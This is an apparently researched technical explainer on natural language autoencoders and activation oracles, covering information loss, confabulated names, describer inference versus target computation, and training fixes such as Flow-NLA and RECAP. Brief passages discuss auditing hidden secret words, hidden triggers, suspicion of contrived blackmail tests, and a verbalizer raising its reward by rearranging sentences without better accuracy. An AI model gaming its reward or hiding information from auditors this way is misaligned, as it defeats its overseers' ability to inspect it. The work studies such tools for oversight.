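A description may omit some information because the activation never held it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor changes to the method improved the results after the first 100 iterations. The researchers suggest that an activation may hold little about what the model would have answered without the hint. If so, even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't help show that the hint caused the error.

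### Calendars, colours and other curves

The text may lose quantities that vary continuously. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, collects examples of curved arrangements in activations. In language models, the days of the week and the months of the year form loops, and historical years lie along a smooth curve. Image models arrange colours on surfaces by hue, saturation and lightness.

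Words can often give a position on such a curve. There are only twelve months, so naming one takes fewer than four bits, and a trained reconstructor could learn to map "March" to the right point on the loop. The FVE would then be high, but a reader who saw the word "March" would not learn that the model arranges the months in a circle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs show what an activation encodes at one point and currently give no insight into the geometry of representations.

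Vague text causes a different problem. Suppose a two-number activation places the months evenly around a circle of radius 1, with June opposite December. The description "a summer month" leaves June, July and August possible. The reconstructor's best guess is their average, which lies in the direction of July, 0.91 from the centre. The description "a month with a solstice" rules out more months, leaving only June and December, but their average is the centre of the circle, which is also the average of all twelve months.

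Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, proved the general result behind this example. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of the activations for which the verbalizer might write the description $z$. When activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the smallest possible average error is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-u\rVert^2\mid z\right]=2-2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

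The error is about 0.18 for the summer months, but for the solstice months it is 2, the same as with no description. Training therefore doesn't reward a statement that narrows down the possibilities without moving their average, even if the reconstructor is perfect. The missing information in such a case is easy to express in words.

An average of points on a curve usually lies off the curve, and a network may not be able to process it. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car driving in a valley. The model's internal vectors for different car positions formed a string-like curve. Moving a vector along the curve moved the predicted car smoothly up and down the hill, but moving it in a straight line between two positions garbled the predicted images or made the car jump to another place. This was a toy model of images, so language models may not be affected as badly.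 But squared error can reward a reconstructor for producing this kind of in-between vector when the text is vague.

Descriptions of separate points can also leave out what the points have in common. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* found that sparse autoencoders trained on real networks spread each curve over many partly shared directions. On a curve for temperature, one direction was labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another, at the far end, had a label about extreme heat. Each label was accurate for its own region. Another curve arranged words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Its directions had 23 labels, including ones about words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "Port" and descriptions of triangles, but none mentioned rhyme.

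An NLA could in principle generate a description saying that a word rhymes with "door", but it describes only one activation at a time. Goodfire's researchers needed many activations to recover whole curves, because they grouped directions that tend to be active in related patterns. To find a curve with an NLA, somebody would have to compare many descriptions in a similar way, and the descriptions might not mention the property that orders the curve.

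### Concepts that have no word

A model may also use concepts that people have never named. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in a 2025 position paper that existing vocabulary is not enough to understand AI and that people should coin new words for what models learn. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes this proposal and the experiments that followed it.

The researchers teach a model a new word by freezing all its weights and training only the embedding of one added vocabulary item. In one experiment, they trained the word on very terse, single-sentence answers to prompts that ended with a request for that kind of answer. When they asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms of the new word, one of those it gave was "lack", which looked like a mistake.

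The researchers checked by putting "lack" into the prompt in place of the new word. When asked for a "lack answer" with a recipe for tiramisu, the model replied, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." A request for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone. The effect partly carried over to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a synonym for the model but seems odd to people.

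The experiment is limited evidence for nameless concepts, because "terse" is a reasonable English word for the answers. It shows that the word a model responds to can differ from the word a person would choose. This is still a problem for NLAs. If a verbalizer wrote "lack" and the reconstructor interpreted it as the model does, the FVE would be high, but a reader would be misled.

Coining words for concepts that otherwise take a whole paragraph to describe could make descriptions shorter. But readers would have to learn each new word from examples of its use, much as they now work out what a sparse autoencoder's direction represents.

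### Using descriptions in place of internal values

Researchers tried to replace parts of a network with descriptions before NLAs existed. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a small early language model. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well these predictions matched the real values. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

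The researchers thought that some neurons might respond to many unrelated things, or to a single concept that people have no word for. They also pointed out that their explanations covered only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

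EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, went further and put the predicted values back into a running model. It used a sparse autoencoder for layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 directions, or latents, of which around 50 are active at any token. The researchers replaced the autoencoder's encoder with another language model, which read the text and a description of each latent and predicted how active that latent was. The decoder then turned the predictions into an activation for Gemma.

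In preliminary tests, replacing the whole encoder this way almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance. To find out why, the researchers split the task into parts and made each one easier.

They first checked how many active latents the simulation would have to identify. When they used the true values of only the strongest 20 percent, the KL divergence between Gemma's original and altered predictions was of the same order of magnitude as when they used all of them. When they chose latents at random instead, they needed most of them to get a similar result.

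In the next test, Llama 3.1 8B received 32-token text sequences and had to pick out the latents active at the last token from a list of every active latent and 1,000 inactive ones. With the better set of descriptions, it found 42 percent of the active latents. A version almost nine times as large found 44 percent. The smaller model found 58 percent when it was also given the reliability of each description in earlier tests.

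The researchers supplied the true strengths of the latents and left out all false positives, but the result still depended on which latents the model had missed. When it missed some of the strongest, the KL divergence could exceed 10 nats. At 10 nats, the altered model assigns words sampled from the original model about 1/22,000 of their original probability, on a geometric average.

False alarms would have made the results much worse. The simulation correctly rejected about 90 percent of the inactive latents. Applied to all 131,000 latents, it would add about 13,000 false ones to the 50 real ones. The researchers estimate that it would have to reject at least 99.9 percent of the inactive latents. Raising the required confidence to 99.9 percent didn't solve the problem, because the simulation still selected about 170 latents, which rarely included a correct one.

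It also predicted strengths poorly. When the researchers asked it to rate the strength of latents known to be active from 0 to 9, the correlation between its ratings and the true strengths was between 0.16 and 0.21. A description such as "words about cold weather" may explain when a latent becomes active without indicating how active it will be in a particular sentence.

The experiment used models that are now old, and a current model would probably do better. Each of EleutherAI's descriptions also had to cover every use of a latent, whereas an NLA's verbalizer writes a new description for each activation, and its reconstructor learns to interpret that kind of text. The failure therefore doesn't predict how an NLA would perform, but it does show that a description can look accurate on its own and still be useless for running the model.

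### Putting a reconstruction back into the model

The same test is possible for any method that produces a reconstruction. The experimenter replaces an activation with its reconstruction, lets the model continue, and measures how much worse its predictions become. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the result as a share:

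$$\text{CE recovered}=\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{recon}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $\text{CE}_{\text{clean}}$ is the cross-entropy of the unaltered model, and $\text{CE}_{\text{recon}}$ and $\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ are the cross-entropies with the reconstruction and a vector of zeros inserted, respectively. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0.

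This share can make serious damage look small because it is measured against the much greater damage done by replacing the activation with zeros. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the increase in cross-entropy itself for nine models, from 0.08 nats for Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 for Pythia-6.9B. These increases lower the typical probability of the right token by about 8 and 21 percent respectively. If zeros hypothetically raised the cross-entropy to 12 nats in both models, the shares recovered would be 0.99 and 0.97.

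The researchers also tried handling the direction of greatest variance separately and restoring it after the reconstruction. This reduced the damage by 44 percent on Qwen-2.5-7B, but by no more than 11 percent on the other eight models. In those eight, most of the damage must have come from errors in directions with less variance.

Reinsertion reveals more than FVE because it weighs each error by its effect on the rest of the network. If $e$ is the error in a reconstruction, FVE depends only on its squared length, $e^\top e$. For small errors, the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions is approximately

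$$\tfrac12\,e^\top F e$$

where $F$ is a matrix that records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction (the Fisher information). Suppose the activation has two numbers, and the sensitivities are 0.01 for the first and 4 for the second. An error of 0.5 in the first number gives a divergence of 0.00125, and the same error in the second gives 0.5. The FVE is identical, but the second error does 400 times as much damage.

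An NLA's errors can be sizable. The Qwen2.5-7B reconstructions in the lineup experiment were off by about 22 degrees, so for vectors of equal length the error is about 0.38 times as long as the activation. The push that changed Opus 4.6's rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" was not much longer, at 0.5 times. An error in a random direction would usually affect the model much less than a chosen push of the same length. It therefore matters a lot whether an NLA's errors point in harmless directions, which the FVE doesn't measure.

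No published study seems to have measured this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how inserting their NLAs' reconstructions affects cross-entropy or KL divergence. Their closest test was the direct replacement in the rhyme experiment, which worked on Haiku 3.5 but not on Opus 4.6.

A proper test would need a manageable amount of compute. EleutherAI used 100 sequences of 64 tokens, or 6,400 activations. At 500 tokens per description, an NLA would write about 3.2 million tokens. NLAs discard the length of an activation, so the experimenters would rescale each reconstruction to the original length before inserting it. They would also replace the activation at a single token in some runs and at every token in others, since the model can often recover a missing fact from neighbouring tokens.

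The most informative control would be a vector at the same angle from the activation as the reconstruction, but in a random direction. If the reconstruction did less damage than this control, the text would be preserving the information that the model uses most, whereas more damage would mean that the text mainly loses information the model needs. Comparing the reconstruction with that of a sparse autoencoder with the same FVE would then show whether the damage comes from using text or from compression in general. Both methods might still do substantial damage. EleutherAI cites work by Gao and colleagues in which inserting the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents reduced GPT-4's performance to about that of a model trained with 90 percent less compute.

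Good predictions after reinsertion wouldn't prove that a description is true, because the description could carry information in a private code. Losing rare information, such as a hidden trigger that matters in one conversation out of a million, would barely change the average cross-entropy. To detect such a loss, experimenters would have to insert the reconstruction at a point where the model's answer depends on that information, as in the role-swap test.

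## Whether the text comes from the activation or from the describing model's own inference

Putting a reconstruction back into the target would show how much useful information a description preserves, but not which model inferred what the description states. A verbalizer is a capable language model, so it can recover part of the input from an activation, reason about it, and write down a conclusion that the target never reached.

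### Three sources of a true statement

Suppose the target processes "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". To answer, it has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. A description of the activation at the last word, taken from a middle layer, mentions Austin. Austin is correct, but it could have come from three sources:

- The target had already computed the answer. The activation encodes Austin, and the describing model, or describer, reads it.
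- The activation holds only the ingredients, which are Dallas and a request for the capital of its state. The describer works out the rest.
- The activation holds only something vaguer, such as a question about the capital of a big southern state. The describer supplies "Austin" from general knowledge, because Texas is a good guess.

A describer that works from the ingredients also needs general knowledge, such as where Dallas is. But the ingredients determine the answer, whereas the vaguer activation could equally come from a question about Miami.

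Two experiments would tell these sources apart. The table shows which city the description would name in each case:

| Change | Target had computed the answer | Activation held the ingredients | Describer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about Miami instead of Dallas | Tallahassee | Tallahassee | Austin |
| Train only the target to believe that Dallas is in Oklahoma | Oklahoma City | Austin | Austin |

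The Oklahoma experiment works only if the describing model hasn't learned the same falsehood as the target. In an NLA, the describing model is the verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target, so experimenters would have to train the NLA before teaching the target the falsehood.

### Methods that answer in text without a reconstruction test

Most experiments on this problem have used describers that were not trained to support a reconstruction. Two early examples are Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) and SelfIE (Chen and colleagues, 2024). *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains how they work. A researcher gives the describer a prompt such as "The official currency of x" and replaces the describer's vector at "x" with the target's activation at the last token of the target's input. The describer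 then continues the text. If the describer is a copy of the target, it needs no training, because it already processes vectors of this kind. Otherwise, the researcher has to fit an affine map from the target's activations to the describer's.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt first published in 2024, trains the describer to answer questions about the target's activations. The describer receives the activations from every token at one layer, along with a question whose answer is known. In one example, the question is how the assistant will express itself, and the correct answer mentions metaphors from art and design.

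Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training. An activation oracle learns from the LatentQA questions, from yes/no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment is positive), and from predicting the words just before or after an activation. According to Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the program adds the activation to the oracle's own vector after the second layer, scaled to the same length:

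$$x' = x+\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the oracle's vector at the chosen position and $h$ is the target's activation. When Bauer and colleagues instead replaced a token's embedding, as NLAs do, their Qwen3-8B oracles did considerably worse, though the researchers made no formal comparison.

Researchers can train an oracle to predict nearby words using any amount of text, because the task needs no labels. But this also trains the oracle to recover its target's input. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, by Jakkli and colleagues, argues that this explains many apparent successes. An oracle can answer by paraphrasing the text it has recovered, which the paper calls text inversion. It can also answer from its own general knowledge. NLAs receive related training from the summaries in their warm start.

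### A baseline that receives only the text

Li and colleagues asked whether Patchscopes and LatentQA training convey *privileged* information, which someone could get from the target model's internals but not by prompting it. They used six tasks from earlier evaluations of these methods. Each task is to give a fact about a named subject, such as a country's currency, the sport an athlete plays or the company behind a product. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

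For comparison, they gave the same model the input text and the question, but no activations. These are the average scores over the six tasks:

| Model | LatentQA training | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average. On Llama, the LatentQA describer did significantly better on athletes' sports and positions, but significantly worse on where foods come from. The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. Running the same Llama evaluation in a different order raised their average to 0.49.

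The baseline shows that these tasks can't reveal whether the describers relied on recovered text, because either model could infer "dollar" from "United States". High scores on such tasks are only evidence that the activation still contains the input.

Li and colleagues tested whether recovered text was enough to answer the questions. They trained another model to reconstruct the input from layer-15 activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama. With activations from every token, the reconstructions matched the input nearly word for word, and Llama averaged 0.64, the same as the LatentQA describer.

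Reconstructions from a single activation, which is all an NLA receives, were much looser. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was reconstructed as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The best of these reconstructions still led to an average score of 0.31, compared with 0.10 for Patchscopes when it used the same layer and one attempt. The 0.38 for Patchscopes in the table came from inserting the activation at each of the describer's 32 layers and accepting a correct answer from any of them.

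*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) bases its method on text inversion. One model recovers a text from the activation without receiving any question, and a separate model answers from that text alone. This makes an answer easier to trace, since a reader can check whether the recovered text supports it. But the recovered text is an estimate of the input. If it contains "Dallas" and the answer is "Austin", the answering model made the inference, and the reader still doesn't know whether the target model had made it too.

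### When the describer and the target know different things

Li and colleagues then ran a version of the Oklahoma experiment. They invented 72 people and fine-tuned the target on 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each, covering six attributes such as country, favourite food and favourite sport. The describer never received these texts. The target then processed a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the describer had to give the person's attributes.

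There were three versions of the data. The scores are for the LatentQA describer on a person's country:

| Version | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the name | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan | 0.72 |
| Shuffled attributes | Mohammad Aziz, from France | 0.03 |
| Invented names and attributes | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria | 0.00 |

The shuffled version shows that the 0.72 did not come from privileged information, even though it is twice the text-only score of 0.36. When the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the describer still tended to answer with the country that suits his name. Across all the people, it gave the country that suited the name 94 percent of the time.

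With invented names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target could recall them with accuracies between 0.50 and 0.92. The activation may not have held these attributes, so the scores don't necessarily mean that the describers failed to read it. For example, nothing in particular prompts the target to retrieve a favourite sport after "My name is Gravos Brixuna". In a related experiment with at most ten possible values per attribute, a linear probe on such activations averaged only 0.25.

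Another result from that experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained the describer on facts about invented people and had it read activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned those facts. A describer that reported only what the target knew would have scored zero, but this one averaged 0.27. When the target had learned the facts and the describer hadn't, the average was 0.24. Guessing among ten equally common values would give 0.10, so part of both scores is probably luck, but there is no sign that the target's knowledge mattered more than the describer's.

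The question can also supply the answer. For a text about a New Zealand coin, Li and colleagues asserted a wrong answer in the currency question, and the describer replied that the currency was "indeed the Shekel". An NLA's fixed prompt avoids this problem.

A describer from another model family would be less likely to share the target's knowledge and mistakes. In Li and colleagues' tests, a Ministral describer trained on Llama's activations scored no more than 0.20 on any of the six tasks. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports more success with a single Qwen3-4B describer for several models. This describer often conveyed the gist of a text about as well as one from the target's own family, but did worse on precise facts. Small misalignments between the two models' activation spaces might explain the gap, but so could the knowledge a model shares with its copy.

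These experiments used question-answering describers and models of about eight billion parameters, so their error rates don't carry over to NLAs. The designs do.

### How Qwen multiplies

One informal experiment used Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to study how the model multiplies. Asked for 7 × 24, Qwen correctly wrote 168, one digit at a time. Just before it wrote "1", the NLA's description mentioned 9 × 12 = 108. Before "6", it mentioned 2 × 8 = 16, and before "8", 12 × 14 = 168. Each of these products contains the digit Qwen was about to write, in the same position from the left. Across all the problems tested, this happened 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when the experimenter shuffled the descriptions.

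Qwen appears to solve an easier problem for each digit, but the verbalizer might have recovered the two factors and multiplied them itself. To check, the experimenter examined 137 digits that Qwen got wrong. The descriptions pointed to Qwen's wrong digit 88 times (64 percent) and to the correct digit once. A verbalizer that multiplied correctly would have produced the correct digit far more often.

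This rules out a verbalizer that is better at arithmetic than its target, but not one that makes the same mistakes, as this one may because it started as a copy of Qwen. The experimenter also didn't separate cases in which Qwen had already written a wrong digit earlier in the same answer. It would be useful to give Qwen each problem again in different words. If Qwen repeated its own wrong digit about 64 percent of the time, a verbalizer that worked out the answer itself from the same factors could explain the result.

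Editing the descriptions gave little evidence that they described Qwen's own computation. When the experimenter changed the digit in a description and inserted the activation reconstructed from the edited text, Qwen wrote the intended digit only about 5 percent of the time.

An interpretability researcher at Anthropic replied with a patching experiment. They recorded Qwen's activations on many multiplication prompts and inserted vectors associated with one answer into runs that should produce another. If a layer holds the product in a form that later layers can use, Qwen should write the transplanted answer. Qwen hardly ever did so when the vectors were inserted at layer 20, the layer this NLA reads. The effect appeared between layers 22 and 24 and was complete by layer 24.

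The original experimenter then trained linear probes to predict the digit. At layer 20, the probe was right only 50.8 percent of the time, but the correct digit was among its top three guesses 90 percent of the time. The experimenter concluded that the verbalizer does some of the arithmetic but doesn't have to do much. However, a probe can mislead in the same way. This one was about as confident at layer 5, where Qwen had probably not begun to multiply, so the probe may have been picking up traces of the factors. Patching is better evidence of what the target has computed because the target's own later layers have to use the inserted vector.

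Most likely, the layer-20 activation holds the factors and a partly worked-out result, and the verbalizer completes it. If so, the descriptions would predict Qwen's output well but overstate how much of the result Qwen had computed by that layer.

Another informal study tested three released NLAs on about 900 maths problems that the models had to answer immediately. One problem asked for the smallest positive $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma-3-27B gave 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561. When the experimenters edited this mistake out of the description and steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6.

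Two controls weaken this apparently strong evidence that the description had found the cause of the error. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and Gemma's answer, without the description. Across 65 promising cases, steering with the edit for the same problem corrected 11 answers and steering with the edit for a random other problem corrected 10, so disturbing the activation was apparently often enough to correct the answer.

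In the same study, an activation oracle received the activations at the words of a problem and wrote out a solution even when its target, Qwen3-8B, had got the problem completely wrong. In those cases, the oracle was clearly working out the solution itself from information about the problem in the activations.

### Claims that have passed a control

A simple way to detect guessing is to change only the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this for a method that ranks candidate phrases, swapping the activation while keeping the candidates fixed. NLAs passed a similar test in the word analogies of *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. But this kind of test can't show whether the target had computed an answer or the describer inferred it from other information in the activation.

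The Taboo models provide a stricter test because they learn the secret word through fine-tuning, so the text need not contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used an oracle trained only on the original model's activations. The oracle recovered the exact word 93 percent of the time from models that gave hints. Hints make the test easy, since an oracle that recovers "it has leaves and a trunk" can guess "tree". However, recovery remained strong when the models refused to help and in a same-text condition. It was weaker for models trained to be strict about keeping the secret.

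*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applies the same reasoning to NLAs, using models that process the same text but hide different words. A verbalizer that only rewrote the text would give the same description for every model. The claim that describers can reveal a concept the target represents but doesn't output has therefore passed the most important control.

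Describers find Taboo words but missed the shuffled countries in Li and colleagues' experiment, and the reason for this is less clear. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the difference, because "France" is as ordinary a word as "moon". The secret word may stay active in a Taboo model throughout a conversation, since it affects everything the model says, whereas a person's country matters only when somebody asks about it. If so, describers are better at revealing information a model is currently using than information it has only stored.

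Some describers also outperform a model that has the full text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate with NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than with the text itself. Bauer and colleagues similarly report that, on questions about why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, more than Qwen3-8B did with the full text.

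These results pass the test that the older methods failed in Li and colleagues' experiments, but they don't show that the target had inferred the age or the period. The verbalizer may have recovered features of the style and made that inference itself, since it learned in training to comment on texts in a way that an ordinary chat model doesn't. A fairer baseline would be a copy of Qwen trained to write the same kind of description from the text. The gain may still be small for an auditor, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

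Claims about why a model did something have done worse. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Such questions are a good test of privileged information because the correct answer depends on the target model and isn't stated in the text.

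Descriptions of suspicion and motives have not yet been tested with a control as strict as the one for Taboo words. Even if an activation held only the details of a blackmail story, the verbalizer could infer that the scenario was contrived. Neither the steering experiments nor the hidden-motive audit rules this out. A more direct test would be to train an NLA on a model, then fine-tune only the model to take such stories at face value. If the unchanged verbalizer still described the story as a test, the suspicion would probably be coming from the verbalizer rather than the activation.

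## The case that better training can reduce the losses and the inventions

A verbalizer does not have to invent names just because it writes in English. Where a false name helps the reconstructor, a true one might help just as much. If so, rewarding true names would make descriptions more accurate without lowering the FVE.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* tested this idea. In its NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations had no support in the input. The experimenter added a reward term for the share of a description's specifics that also occur in the input. If a description mentions Jake and 17 but the input mentions only Jake, the description scores 0.5. After 800 more training steps, this share had risen from 0.124 to 0.417 on held-out data, while the FVE rose only from 0.413 to 0.419.

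The share of unsupported specifics fell from about 88 to 58 percent, and the reconstruction did not get worse. But this is an informal result on one model, and the experimenter reports no comparison run with 800 more steps of the old reward. The new reward term also checks only whether a name occurs, so "The nurse treated the doctor" would score as well as "The doctor treated the nurse".

More ambitious proposals change the reconstruction reward itself, the target model, or the activations that the verbalizer receives. All are based on the view that the faults come from how NLAs are currently trained rather than from the use of language.

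### Descriptions get more useful and less reliable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B) and found that the rate rose.

They used another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to judge the descriptions. To measure usefulness, they gave the judge only a description and asked it questions about the hidden text, such as its topic or tense. The judge also had to pick the true continuation from ten candidates and predict whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. To measure confabulation, they showed the judge the text as well and had it check each claim in the description against the text. A last test counted writing defects, such as repetition, unfinished sentences and contradictions.

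One text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen description called him Kristopher Ellis and later Tracy Ellzell, so it was both false and inconsistent.

As the FVE rose, the descriptions became more useful, but unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. An index combining the two correlated with the FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. All of these quantities change during training, so the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes worse descriptions.

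In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76 and 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This standard is strict because it counts any claim that the text neither states nor implies. The judge did not assess predictions about later text or claims about the model's hidden computation.

### Rewarding more than one best guess

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to predict a single vector. Their theorem, described earlier, implies that a description gets no reward for ruling out possibilities unless doing so also changes the average of those that remain.

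Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). One description leaves all four possible. A second description, "horizontal", leaves only (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The mean of the possible activations is (0, 0) in both cases, so the second description scores no higher than the first.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. Its task is to remove the noise. The noisy copy is

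$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon,\qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and $a$ and $b$ set the mixture.

In the example, let the true activation be (1, 0) and let $b$ be 0.6 times $a$. Suppose the noisy copy, divided by $a$, is (0.55, 0.50). Without a useful description, the reconstructor should assign a probability of 51 percent to (1, 0) and 44 percent to (0, 1). Its best estimate is then about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal", which was worthless before, now rules out (0, 1), which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to 0.008.

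The amount of noise matters. With almost none, the copy gives the answer away, and with nothing else, the task is the old one again. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

$$R(h,z)=-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\right]d\lambda$$

Here $z$ is the description, $\lambda$ is the logarithm of $a^2/b^2$, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the activation, because the noisy copy is a known mixture of the two. (In practice, the program first rescales the activation's coordinates.)

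This sum is useful because it gives a lower bound on a likelihood:

$$\log p(h\mid z)\ge R(h,z)-c(h)$$

The left-hand side measures how probable the real activation is under a reconstructor, given the description. The term $c(h)$ is the same for every description of one activation, so it cancels when GRPO compares those descriptions. The standard reward is also a kind of log-likelihood, but for a model in which the possible activations cluster around one direction, whereas Flow-NLA's reconstructor can represent several clusters. With ideal denoising, the horizontal description gains about 0.69 nats (one bit) on average, which is the expected gain from halving the possibilities.

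### What Flow-NLA improved

The table compares the standard reward with Flow-NLA late in training. Higher is better for the first two scores, which measure usefulness, and lower is better for the last two.

| Model and reward | Questions about the text | Predicting behaviour | Claims without support | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
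| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma, standard | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus, standard | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions contained fewer unsupported claims and writing errors on all three models. They remained about as useful overall, though they became somewhat worse for predicting the behaviour of Qwen and Apertus.

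Most claims were still unsupported. Over the second half of training, Flow-NLA's rate of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, while the standard reward raised the rate by as much as 11 percentage points. The new reward mainly keeps training from making confabulation worse, and does little about the guesses the verbalizer learned from its warm-start summaries.

The theory doesn't fully explain the improvement either. It shows why the standard reward misses some useful information, but not why the new one should discourage false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong name still earns reward if it makes the activation easier to predict. They also changed more than the reward formula. For example, Flow-NLA scores descriptions with a running average of the reconstructor's recent weights, while the standard method uses only the current ones. Steadier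 scoring might itself make odd conventions less likely to develop. The researchers say that differences between the runs limit how much they can attribute to the reward alone.

### An audit of 1,517 claims

A better reward can't make a verbalizer report a fact that the activation doesn't hold in a readable form. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* argues that many specifics in NLA descriptions are of this kind.

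The paper audited Anthropic's NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from the NLA's descriptions, and an editor model changed them one at a time. The original descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.02 for 4.2 percent of the claims, by more than 0.05 for 2.1 percent, and by more than 0.10 for 1.6 percent.

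The final editor made clean changes 99.3 percent of the time. An alternative editor model often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims appear to matter. In a check with a topic that the activation did encode, the test detected the topic only 28 percent of the time, so the experimenter treats the 2 percent figure as a lower bound.

This seems to conflict with *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, which found that replacing all the specifics at once lowered the FVE of Anthropic's public NLAs by 0.394. The two results are based on different scores, but both could be right. If a description had twenty details and each contributed 0.015, the audit would miss every one, although together they would contribute 0.3.

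Linear probes were also poor at recovering specifics. After a correction for guessing, they recovered specific facts from a single activation about 6 percent of the time and the general subject about 18 percent of the time. The experimenter also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction. The verbalizer learned to raise its reward by merging and rearranging its sentences, but the audit results did not improve.

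### Training the target model to be readable

The paper's solution, called RECAP, changes the target model. During training, small linear classifiers called heads read the activations at one layer and predict chosen facts about the text. Their errors count towards the target's own training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $w$ scales the second. If a head can't detect that "compass" appeared earlier in the story, training adjusts the target's weights until it can, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged.

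The facts come from the text, not from the NLA. When the experimenter instead trained the target to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, the target lost information, because a reconstruction lacks whatever the description left out.

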